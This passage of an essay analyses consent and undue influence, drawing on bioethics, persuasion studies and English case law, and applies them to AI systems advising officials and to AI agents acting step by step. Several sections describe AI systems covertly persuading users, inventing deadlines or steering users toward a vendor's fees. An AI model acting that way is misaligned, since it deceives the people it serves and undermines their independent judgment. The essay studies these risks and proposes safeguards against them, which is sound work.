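Kiener proposes that a nudge undermines voluntary consent if and only if the doctor could not justify it to the patient. The doctor must have a good answer to why it was permissible to get the patient's consent in this way, even if she never asks. The answer has to meet three principles: the doctor must honour the patient's trust, respect her right to pursue her own idea of a good life, and assist her decision without illegitimately controlling it. Honouring her trust means not abusing a position of power and not doing anything she would rightly resent on learning of it.

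Under Kiener's test, consent can be invalid even if the nudge was good for the patient. He discusses a woman who refuses a vaccine because of conspiracy theories. Her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda could be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken Americans' health. Her consent to the vaccine is valid if the question makes her see that her theories are baseless, but invalid if she adopts the new theory and the doctor encourages her. The vaccine is equally good for her in both cases.

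This proposal's weakness is that it depends on knowing what the adviser owes the person advised. Doctors' duties are fairly well established, but an AI vendor's duties to a city official are much less clear. Still, the test gives plausible answers in simple cases. Suppose the system puts wheelchair access at the top of each briefing because the official cares about it but tends to forget it. The vendor could tell her so without embarrassment. The vendor would find it much harder to explain that the system sends unpopular plans to her at half past five on Fridays because she approves more of them then.

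### Agreeing to be steered

Some people want an adviser to push them. *Choosing how to decide* (Abernethy, 2026) argues that patients can validly consent to influences that would otherwise be improper. The argument concerns decisions near the end of life, such as choosing between palliative care, assisted dying, and a treatment that prolongs life but has severe side effects.

Abernethy proposes that a clinician who knows the patient well first explain the options as neutrally as possible, then ask how the patient wants to decide. In narrow shared decision-making, the clinician just keeps providing information. In the broad version, the clinician may also recommend an option, question the patient's reasoning and even challenge the patient's values, depending on what the patient has agreed to.

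The main objection is that recommendations and nudges would unduly influence dying patients. Zhou and Shelton, for instance, argue that decisions about death are too personal for doctors to recommend one option over another. Abernethy points out that people often take advice on very personal matters, as when a friend recommends proposing to a partner. A clinician who tries to help patients choose by their own values is not imposing anyone else's, and patients who ask for a recommendation can feel abandoned if the clinician refuses to give one.

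Abernethy's bolder reply is that consent can make an undue influence acceptable. Hypnosis bypasses a person's reasoning, but it is wrong only without their permission. The patient does not have to agree to each nudge separately, just as consenting to surgery does not require consenting to each incision.

A critic could object that patients may agree to this guidance only because they defer to doctors, know too little or fear worse care if they decline. Abernethy's response relies partly on safeguards. The clinician must present both versions neutrally, explain their drawbacks, disclose any conflicts of interest, make clear that nobody will retaliate, and let the patient switch at any time. Abernethy also argues that deference does not by itself invalidate consent, since doctors may operate on patients who agree to surgery largely because a doctor recommended it.

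The hypnosis analogy supports Abernethy's conclusion, but it shows how limited this kind of consent is. A man who agrees to hypnosis to stop smoking has not given the hypnotist permission to make him buy a car. Similarly, an official could ask an AI system to argue with her whenever she neglects wheelchair users, but that request would not permit the system to steer her towards plans that earn the vendor a higher fee. A sentence in the terms of service about "personalised recommendations" would permit even less, because she would probably never read it.

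### How much AI systems influence people

Researchers who study AI influence often use "persuasion" to mean any change in what people think or do, so their results cover good arguments, false claims and manipulation alike.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human who tried to change their mind. They did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

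| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can deliver. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

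The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7. When the researchers contacted participants again four to five months later, neither the AI system nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the opinion experiments, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

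The participants had signed up to be paid for their conversations, unlike most chatbot users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. In that study, 3,160 Americans used a custom chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, then for eight more. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

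Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the stealth persuasion and 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point effect could easily be zero, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

Stealth persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 percent of that group never encountered the subject. Even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and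 was less willing to keep using it, which is a drawback for the provider.

These results are fairly reassuring about chatbots and elections, but less so about the bus plan. The subject comes up whenever a system briefs an official on bus routes, and the system can give her a full argument each time.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a situation more like hers, in which an AI system helps someone choose from a list. They randomly designated a fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 people to pick one book from the catalogue.

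| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% |

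Active persuasion made a large difference, but the order of the list made little. Among people the chatbot openly tried to persuade without a warning, only 22 percent reported noticing any bias. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number who chose sponsored books. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transparency to make influence acceptable, since people can know that a system is promoting something and still follow its advice.

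After the experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. In the groups that had faced active persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, but most of those who had first chosen the book chose it again. The chatbot may have found them books they liked, or its influence may have persisted after the disclosure.

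### Why the size of an effect does not settle the matter

A chatbot may do nothing wrong in moving opinion by 21 points if it gives people accurate arguments they had not heard before, but it may wrong them by moving opinion even one point if it does so on secret instructions. Without the nurse, Betty would not have agreed to surgery, but on Kiener's view her consent is still valid.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Trying to bypass someone's judgment wrongs them even if it fails, while harm from the outcome depends on whether they change their mind and whether the change is bad for them. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, the researchers measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics and how much participants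 changed their beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how much participants changed, so testing one cannot replace testing the other.

Judging whether an influence was legitimate requires looking at how it worked. Hackenburg and colleagues checked persuaders' claims and found that accurate and inaccurate ones were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. An official who feels that good arguments convinced her may therefore be wrong about this, so somebody else has to check the briefing.

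An average effect is also weak evidence about any one approval. Suppose a misleading briefing raises the share of officials who approve a plan from 60 to 70 percent. Most of those who approved it would probably have done so anyway, but we cannot identify them from the figures.

### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The main ban, in Article 5, has four elements:

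- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. For this ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm.

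The false Friday deadline could meet all four elements of the main ban. It is deceptive, and it stops the official from making an informed decision about whether to wait. If she would otherwise have asked for more information and rejected the plan, it also changed her decision. If dialysis patients then miss their appointments, the harm to them counts, even though the system deceived only her. The flattering list would be harder to challenge, because a challenger would have to show that it was purposefully manipulative and that she would have decided differently without it.

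Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This may be reasonable for a legal ban, but it is too narrow a test of consent. If the system invents a deadline to get an official to approve moving one bus stop, probably nobody will suffer significant harm and the ban will not apply. But she agreed because of a false deadline, so the city should tell her the truth and ask her again.

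## Undue influence in the courts

Judges have had to decide when influence goes too far without a settled philosophical definition of manipulation. Under the doctrine of undue influence, they can cancel a gift or contract if they find that a person's apparent consent was not their own free decision. In the leading English case, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), Lord Nicholls thought a precise definition of undue influence impossible because people gain and use influence in too many ways. He asked instead "how the intention was produced", a phrase judges have repeated since 1807.

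Lord Nicholls described two forms of unacceptable influence. One is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence gained through a relationship, perhaps without arguing for anything.

Lawyers also speak of "actual" and "presumed" undue influence. These are two ways of proving the same thing, according to a 2022 Privy Council judgment that Hill (2025) quotes in *Undue Influence*. A person proves actual undue influence with direct evidence of what the other party did. When undue influence is presumed, the court infers it from the relationship and the transaction.

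### A gift to a sisterhood

The classic case of presumed undue influence is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined a religious sisterhood whose rule of poverty required her to give away everything she owned. According to a press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, each new sister was to lay her deed of gift on the altar. Allcard transferred stocks, shares and money to the superior, Miss Skinner. Skinner held them on trust for the community, gained nothing personally and spent the income on welfare work in the local slums (Ridge, 2024, *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion*). Allcard left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and years later she sued for what remained.

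She lost at trial. The Spectator reported that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good advice, though not legal advice, and knew exactly what she had done. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Lindley found no proof that anyone had used influence over her beyond what came with their positions in the sisterhood. He still thought she had given her property under pressure she could not resist while it lasted. No independent person had told her that her vows had no legal force, or that she could not recover her property if she left. The judges would have upheld her claim if she had not waited so long to bring it.

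Lindley went this far for a practical reason. When one person dominates another in private, the victim usually cannot prove it, so the courts make the recipient prove that the gift was free.

### How the presumption works

The Court of Appeal's *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) shows the reasoning step by step. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone, met his neighbour Susan Osborn when he was clinging to railings outside a supermarket. She began doing his shopping, and later provided his meals and visited him in hospital. In autumn 1999 he gave her £297,005, nearly 92 percent of his liquid assets. He died a few weeks later, and a cousin sued to recover the money.

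1. **A relationship of trust.** The person challenging a gift must show that the giver placed trust and confidence in the recipient, or that the recipient had gained ascendancy over the giver. For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law assumes this influence. It makes no such assumption about husband and wife. Osborn conceded that Pritler had trusted her.
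2. **A transaction that calls for explanation.** Lindley's test was whether a gift was too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it. A Christmas present would not qualify, but Osborn conceded that £297,005 did.
3. **A shift in the evidential burden.** The court will now infer undue influence unless the recipient produces evidence against it. The more the giver stands to lose, the stronger this evidence must be.
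4. **Rebuttal.** The recipient has to show that the giver made a free and independent decision. The usual evidence is that a qualified outsider advised the giver, although such advice is neither essential nor always enough.

Osborn won at trial, because the judge believed that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that she had not pressed him. The appeal judges reversed the decision. Pritler had received no advice. Osborn had been "flabbergasted" by the total but never told him what it was, and nobody had warned him that cashing in his investments would create a tax bill of nearly £50,000, when he had only about £27,000 left in cash. Her lawyer argued that she had behaved unimpeachably. The judges doubted this, since she had lied about the money after Pritler's death, but said that even unimpeachable conduct would not have saved the gift.

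Lord Justice Ward endorsed a textbook's remark that the problem in such cases "is not lack of understanding but lack of independence". Yet much of the argument against the gift concerned facts that Pritler did not know. The two problems often go together, because someone who relies on one person for everything may hear only what that person thinks to mention.

The second step, deciding whether a transaction calls for explanation, is the least certain. Ho (2002) objects in *Undue Influence*, a commentary on *Etridge*, that "calling for explanation" only restates the court's conclusion. When a wife guarantees her husband's business debts, one could argue that marriage doesn't explain such a one-sided deal, or that it does, because the family depends on the business for its income. Lord Nicholls simply ruled that these guarantees do not ordinarily call for explanation.

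### When a bank has to act

A bank that wants to enforce one of those guarantees may have done nothing to influence the wife. In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband needed a larger overdraft for his company, and the bank wanted a charge over the couple's home. He told his wife that the charge was limited to £60,000 and would last three weeks. She signed the documents at a branch without reading them. One was a letter confirming that the bank had recommended independent legal advice, although nobody at the branch had suggested it to her. When the overdraft passed £154,000, the bank tried to enforce the charge in full. The House of Lords limited it to £60,000.

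Mrs O'Brien won because her husband had misled her, but the judges applied the same reasoning to undue influence. A bank that accepts a wife's guarantee can see that the deal appears to give her nothing. It should also know that husbands in this position quite often mislead or pressure their wives. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, decided at the same time, a husband had unduly influenced his wife to remortgage their home so he could buy shares. The lender could still enforce the loan because it believed the money was for a second home, which would have benefited both spouses.

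In *Etridge*, which combined eight appeals, the House of Lords turned this into a simple rule. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever one partner offers to guarantee the other's debts, and the rule covers every non-commercial relationship. Despite the phrase, the bank need not investigate the marriage. It must follow what lawyers call the Etridge protocol, which the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) summarises:

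1. The bank writes directly to the wife. It says that it will need written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her that the solicitor has explained the transaction and its practical implications. It also says why: once she signs, she will not be able to dispute that she is bound.
2. It asks her to choose a solicitor to advise her separately from her husband. She may choose his solicitor, but the bank should ask whether she would prefer a different one.
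3. It waits for her own reply before going any further.
4. It supplies information about the husband's finances. If he refuses permission for this, the transaction cannot proceed.
5. If it suspects that someone has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
6. It obtains the solicitor's written confirmation.

According to the Law Society's *Undue influence*, the solicitor should meet the wife face to face without her husband. The solicitor should explain in plain language that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, that the lender may be able to increase the loan without asking her, and that the decision is hers alone. The solicitor should also ask whether she wants to negotiate, for instance by capping the amount. This is likely to take several hours of paid work.

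### A bright line for mixed loans

The rule was harder to apply to loans that were only partly for both partners' benefit. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in late 2011. She had £150,000 in savings and a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building, which already secured one of his debts.

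In 2013 the couple remortgaged the new house with One Savings Bank, which lent £384,000. The same solicitor acted for Bishop, Waller-Edwards and the bank. The bank believed that most of the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy the couple another home. It also required Bishop to clear a £25,000 car loan and £14,500 of credit card debt. Unknown to the bank, £142,000 went to his ex-wife as a divorce payment. The relationship soon ended, and Waller-Edwards, whose pension was £7,000 a year, could not keep up the mortgage payments. In 2021 the bank went to court to repossess the house.

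The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, but ruled that the bank was not put on inquiry because his personal debts made up just over 10 percent of the loan. Two higher courts agreed. The Court of Appeal held that judges should look at the whole loan and decide "as a matter of fact and degree" whether it served his purposes or the couple's.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test and held that a bank is put on inquiry if it can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial loan will pay off one partner's debts. The £39,500 for Bishop's car and credit card was clearly not trivial.

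The bank's lawyer had argued that the test should vary from loan to loan because the risk of undue influence does. Lady Simler replied that the bank's duty does not vary, because it must either follow the whole protocol or do nothing. Guaranteeing a partner's £39,500 debt is just as risky when the couple also borrow other money together. A bank can see whose name is on a car loan, even if it cannot easily find out who drove the car. A simple rule lets staff process applications without judging each relationship, and Lady Simler saw no evidence that it would harm lending much.

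This rule has a gap because it counts only what the bank can see. Bishop's secret £142,000 payment did not count, although it was far larger than the debts that put the bank on inquiry. If he had cleared his car loan and credit card before applying, Waller-Edwards might well have lost. Banks must still respond to "red flags" that suggest undue influence in a particular case, but a careful manipulator will try to avoid raising them.

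Bank staff look for a relationship in which abuse is likely and a deal that seems one-sided, then make sure the weaker party gets outside advice. The advantage is that they do not have to measure a customer's state of mind.

### A refusal of blood

Doctors cannot always work this way, because a patient's decision may involve no bargain. In the Court of Appeal case *Re T* (1992), the patient, T, was a woman of about twenty who was in hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant, in severe pain and taking a narcotic painkiller. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but T had never joined the faith, which rejects blood transfusions.

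After some time alone with her mother, T unexpectedly told a nurse that she did not want a transfusion. She said so again that night, after an ambulance ride with her mother. Staff assured her she would probably not need one, and she signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and T became critically ill and was put on a ventilator. Her father and boyfriend asked a court to let the doctors give her blood.

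The trial judge found that T's mother had influenced her without destroying her will. He allowed the transfusion because he found that T had not meant to refuse blood in an emergency she had not foreseen. The Court of Appeal upheld the result, but Lord Donaldson thought there was ample evidence that T had been unfit to decide, and that her mother's influence would have invalidated the refusal anyway. The mother chose not to testify, so he had to rely on T's condition, their relationship and the timing of what she said.

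Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may persuade a patient, however strongly, as long as the decision remains the patient's own. He said doctors should ask whether she means what she says or is saying it "for a quiet life" or to satisfy someone else. They should consider how tired, ill or depressed she is, and who has been persuading her. The advice is sensible but hard to apply, and he and the trial judge disagreed about the mother's influence on her daughter in this case.

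His criticism of the refusal form is easier to act on. He was "dismayed" by its layout and thought such forms existed mainly to protect hospitals from lawsuits. He suggested separating the hospital's disclaimer from the patient's declaration of her decision. An approval screen has the same fault if the approver closes six bus routes and accepts liability for the consequences with a single click.

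### Protecting adults who have capacity

English courts can also step in while the influence is still going on. The High Court can use a power called its inherent jurisdiction to protect some adults who have the mental capacity to decide but are not free to use it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Inherent Jurisdiction Note* (2016) quotes a 2005 judgment that covers people who are under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to give "a real and genuine consent".

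39 Essex Chambers' case summary, *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012), describes a man living with his elderly parents who was allegedly physically and verbally aggressive to them. He also allegedly controlled whom they saw, tried to make his father sign over the house, and pressed both parents to move his mother into a care home against her wishes. He argued that the Mental Capacity Act had replaced the High Court's power to protect vulnerable adults, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and dismissed his appeal against interim injunctions (Mental Health Law Online, *DL v A Local Authority*, 2012). Garden Court Chambers (2012) describes the power as a "safety net" meant partly to liberate a vulnerable adult's autonomy. In a 2024 judgment published by The National Archives, a judge considered whether to use it for a woman who undoubtedly had the capacity to choose where to live and whom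 to see.

A court trying to free someone from undue influence may start to control that person itself. If a son is threatening his parents, ordering him to stop gives them more choices, but telling them where to live takes choices away. If an AI system had gained undue influence over someone, it would likewise be better to restrict the system than to take over the person's decisions.

### Overpersuasion without a relationship

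A stranger can also exert undue influence. *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (California Court of Appeal, 1966) concerned Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher who had been arrested on charges of homosexual activity. He said that after his release, when he had not slept for forty hours, the school superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. They told him they wanted to help, but he must resign at once and there was no time to see a lawyer. They said that if he refused, the district would dismiss him and publicise the case. He resigned. The charges were dismissed a month later, but the district would not take him back.

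The trial court threw out his lawsuit. The appeal judges revived it on the ground of undue influence, assuming for the moment that his account was true. They found no duress, because the district was entitled to start dismissal proceedings, and no relationship of trust, because employer and employee were negotiating an end to his job. But he had described a vulnerable person under excessive pressure, a combination that could overcome someone's will "without convincing the judgment".

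The judges listed seven signs of overpersuasion. A court may call the pressure excessive if several occur together. The table shows what each might look like in the bus case.

| Sign | Possible equivalent for the official |
|---|---|
| Unusual or inappropriate time | The request arrives at 11 p.m. |
| Unusual place | She has to approve the plan on her phone at a family dinner |
| Demand to finish at once | The approval button disappears after ten minutes |
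| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | Every message warns that the city will run out of money |
| Several persuaders against one person | Five AI agents endorse the plan in turn |
| No outside advisers for the weaker party | She cannot share the briefing with a planner |
| Claims that there is no time to consult one | The system says that a second opinion would take too long |

A city could check most of these signs from its records, without deciding whether the system had "intended" anything. Interpreting the signs takes some judgment, because a burst water main may require an answer at 11 p.m. The judges also warned that people can't use undue influence to get out of an ordinary bad bargain, such as a dress bought from a persuasive saleswoman.

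The court described how the school district could have acted properly. The superintendent could have waited a day or two, called Odorizzi into the office during working hours, explained the options, and told him to consult anyone he liked and return the next day. An approval system could easily take all of these steps.

But an AI system might influence the official without showing any of the seven signs. It could answer her politely for weeks, at times she chose, and always favour the vendor's plans. *Odorizzi* would give her little help. The presumption would suit her situation better because it depends on the relationship.

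### Who is the bank when an AI system advises?

Suppose Frank, a widower, has relied on an AI assistant for a year to read his post, pay his bills and explain his medicines. The assistant recommends that he put nearly all his savings into an annuity, and the insurer pays the assistant's provider a commission. Frank is in the position of the wife in *Etridge*, the provider (acting through the assistant) is in the husband's, and the insurer is in the bank's.

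Frank could argue that he had placed trust and confidence in the provider. There is no fixed list of relevant relationships, though a court might hesitate to say that he trusted a company he never thought about. The size of the investment and the commission would call for explanation. If the insurer knew about both, a court could reasonably require it to follow something like the Etridge protocol before selling him the annuity.

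The first step of the protocol would matter most here. Lord Browne-Wilkinson noted in *O'Brien* that husbands sometimes intercepted banks' written warnings (Auchmuty, 2010, in *Judgment*). An assistant that summarises Frank's post could keep a warning from him by leaving it out, so the insurer should telephone him or write in a way that bypasses the assistant.

The doctrine fits the official who approves bus plans less well. She is not giving away her own property, and Lord Nicholls thought that people in business could generally look after themselves. A court would therefore be unlikely to cancel the city's contract just because she trusted the vendor's system. The city could still use the courts' method. Like the bank, it relies on a person's signature, and it can decide in advance which approvals need an outside check.

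*Waller-Edwards* suggests choosing a trigger that staff can identify from the plan itself. For example, the city could require independent advice whenever the vendor would earn more than a trivial fee from an approval, or whenever a plan closes a route. If the rule covered "high-risk" plans instead, staff would have to argue about which plans qualified, and they would be tempted to call a plan low-risk when they were busy.

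Bright lines have a drawback that the Supreme Court did not have to weigh. A couple may remortgage a few times in their lives, but an official may approve hundreds of changes a year. If the vendor earns a fee on every change, the rule will send even a moved bus stop to an adviser, who will soon stop reading carefully. The fee threshold would have to be high enough to exclude small changes.

### When the advice is a formality

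Mrs Etridge's own case shows how this safeguard can fail. According to Auchmuty, who rewrote the judgment from a feminist perspective, the bank's nominated solicitor had Mrs Etridge sign the charge without explaining it, then told the bank that he had explained it. The House of Lords dismissed her appeal. Auchmuty would have allowed it, because Mr Etridge had withheld important facts from his wife and no one else had told her.

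The judges in *O'Brien* wanted banks to interview wives in person. Banks never did so, because they feared that an interview would expose them to more claims. They relied on solicitors instead, and Ho says they often met the requirements by "a ritual reliance on formality". The *Etridge* protocol is stricter, but a bank can still protect itself with a solicitor's letter.

Even good advice may not protect a client from undue influence. A solicitor with no special reason for concern need not establish that the client is free from it. Estates Gazette points out that independent advice does not mean independent approval. A wife may have every risk explained to her perfectly and still sign because she is afraid of her husband. In *Etridge*, Lord Bingham expected the protocol to virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

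The official's adviser should therefore ask her, without the AI system present, whether she understands the plan and why she wants to approve it. The city should also check whether the advice affects officials' decisions. If an adviser reviews two hundred plans and no official changes, delays or rejects one, the plans may be excellent, but the reviews are more likely to be a formality.

A city might save money by using another AI system as the adviser. A system from a different company would have no stake in the vendor's fee, and courts usually look for that kind of independence. It could probably explain the plan's consequences well. But it might share the first system's mistakes, and an official who defers to one system may defer to both. Their agreement would then reassure her without making her judgment any more independent.

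### Influence that benefits nobody

The doctrine of undue influence developed in cases about people who took money or property. Lord Nicholls described the wrongdoer as someone who "preferred his own interests", which does not fit an AI system that steers people by accident and makes no money for anyone. For example, the city could build its own planning system, with no vendor and no fee, and a flaw in its training could make it consistently overstate the case for closing routes.

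*Allcard* suggests that undue influence does not require personal gain, since Miss Skinner kept nothing for herself, and *Hammond* suggests that it does not require wrongdoing either. In *Re T* the mother presumably believed she was saving her daughter's soul, but Lord Donaldson cared only about whether the decision was really T's.

The theory behind the doctrine is less settled. Ho notes that the House of Lords did not say whether courts intervene because the stronger party behaved badly or because the weaker party's consent was defective, and suggests that both play a part. A flawed system with a blameless owner can exert undue influence only if defective consent is enough without bad behaviour. That view is more useful for judging approvals, because an official who was steered by accident has decided no more independently than one who was steered on purpose.

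Undue influence is harder to detect and undo when no one benefits from it. An unexplained £297,005 in a neighbour's account is an obvious warning, but with the city's system there is no such payment to find. The city would have to look for other things that call for explanation, such as an official who has protected hospital routes for ten years and suddenly approves closing two of them.

The usual remedy also assumes that there is something to give back. Osborn could return Pritler's money, and the city could reopen the routes, but nobody could undo a missed dialysis appointment. Allcard lost her claim because she waited too long to bring it after leaving the sisterhood. An official who still relies on the system every day may have even less reason to revisit her old approvals, so the city should set a date to review them with someone who does not use the system.

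## Approving a series of actions by an AI agent

An official approves a plan to close six bus routes with one signature, but carrying it out takes many more steps. An AI agent might publish new timetables, email the drivers, cancel a contract with a bus operator and delete old schedules, asking her permission for each step. She could answer every request, approve the whole job at the start, or let software answer for her. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they want to use one blood sample in many studies.

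### How far one yes reaches

Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, distinguish three kinds of consent to research:

- Specific consent covers one research project.
- Broad consent covers a category of research.
- Blanket consent covers all research.

Researchers must ask a donor again before using her blood to study heart disease if she gave specific consent to a diabetes study, but not if she gave broad consent to research on chronic illness. Similarly, the official could approve one email to drivers, any step needed to publish the timetables, or any step the agent identifies as necessary for the plan.

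Critics of broad consent object that nobody can inform a donor about studies that don't exist yet. Ploug and Holm reply that she can still have general information about future research, and can insist on specific consent if that isn't enough. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* describes an expert workshop at the US National Institutes of Health where most participants accepted broad consent if it came with oversight. On this view, the donor consents to a system of governance in which an ethics board judges each study for her. The article criticises a proposed federal rule that would have kept broad consent but removed the independent review.

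Donors and patients differ in how they want to be asked for consent. In *Implications for Precision Accelerated Clinically Embedded Research (PACER)*, most participants opposed reusing one consent for several studies, though a few would accept it if it expired or they could opt out of each study. Ploug and Holm propose "meta consent", in which people choose in advance how researchers should ask them. They tested the idea in an app with 221 Danes. For private commercial research, 62 percent chose "ask always" and 15 percent chose "always allowed". For public research, the figures were 30 and 45 percent.

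### Which rights a person can give up

Someone who waives a consent right gives up being told or being asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that bioethicists usually disapprove when patients tell a doctor to do whatever seems best. But they readily accept some smaller waivers. For example, *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, a paper on an aggressive brain cancer, holds that patients may decline to hear their prognosis, and that doctors should respect this but ask again at important points in treatment.

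Patients vary in how much they want to delegate. *Patients' perceived purpose of clinical informed consent* cites older North American data in which 57 percent preferred to leave decisions to others, and a New Zealand study in which 64 percent preferred to choose their procedure alone. The article also presents an argument against delegating, drawn from John Stuart Mill. On this argument, a patient who hands over her decisions gains freedom of choice but loses autonomy, like a monk who freely chooses to obey his superiors.

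Defenders of waivers answer that consent is a patient's right, not her duty. Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, conclude that neither side can justify an extreme position. An unlimited right to remain ignorant doesn't follow even if autonomy means doing what one wants, and defining autonomy as a duty to govern oneself doesn't rule out every such right.

Bioethicists most readily accept waivers that a person can take back. A patient who says "decide for me unless I tell you otherwise" can resume control later. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that nobody may be able to give up the right to leave a clinical trial, just as nobody can sell themselves into slavery. But the right to take back control is of little use to patients who never hear that anything has gone wrong, so doctors have good reason to keep asking them.

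The official can therefore reasonably tell the agent to stop asking about each email. She should keep the power to halt the agent, and it should report to her at points where she might want to halt it, such as before it cancels the operator's contract.

### Stopping halfway

The right to withdraw was once much weaker. *The evolution of withdrawal* points out that the Nuremberg Code let a subject end an experiment only if continuing seemed impossible to him. Later commentators hold that participants may leave at any time without giving a reason.

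Leaving a study does not undo everything. The long-running studies described in *Handling ethical, legal and social issues in birth cohort studies* let participants refuse further contact, cut the link to their health records, or have their samples removed, but researchers cannot withdraw data they have already analysed. Leaving can also be dangerous. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* discusses volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect. If they leave before treatment, they may become seriously ill or infect other people.

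An agent can create the same problem. If the official stops it after it has deleted the old timetables but before it has published the new ones, passengers will have no timetable at all. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents. For the official to be able to interrupt the agent safely, it needs a stop button, but it should also publish the new timetables before deleting the old ones and tell her what state the city would be in if she stopped it now.

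### Why irreversible steps need more consent

Nurses do not explain the risks at length before drawing blood. It is enough that the patient sees the needle and holds out an arm, although forcing a patient who refuses would still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent may therefore be a set of requirements, some of which apply only when more is at stake.

Most of the reasons for requiring consent explain why it matters more when a step has higher stakes. A mistake is worse when the step could change someone's life, and the person's own values matter more. If a step can barely harm anyone, consent offers little protection, and explaining the step carefully takes far more effort than it is worth.

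Consent to an irreversible action must meet an even higher standard because the person approving it cannot withdraw consent once the action is taken. An official who wrongly approves a draft timetable can correct it later, but if she wrongly approves deleting the city's only passenger records, she cannot recover them.

| Step | Can the city undo it? | What the agent might have to do |
|---|---|---|
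| Draft a timetable | Yes, at no cost | Tell her afterwards |
| Email 200 drivers | Only by sending a correction | Show her the email and the list of recipients |
| Cancel the operator's contract | Perhaps, for a penalty | Ask separately and state the penalty |
| Delete the only passenger records | No | Ask separately, wait a day and get a second person's approval |

If an agent asked her to approve all four steps with the same box and button, it would not help her see which step deserved an hour of thought.

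### When people stop reading

Asking about every action takes time and can also make people less careful. Ploug and Holm warn that people who face too many consent requests start to answer out of habit, and that consent given this way no longer protects them. *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* compares this to installing software, where people click through the terms to reach the program they want.

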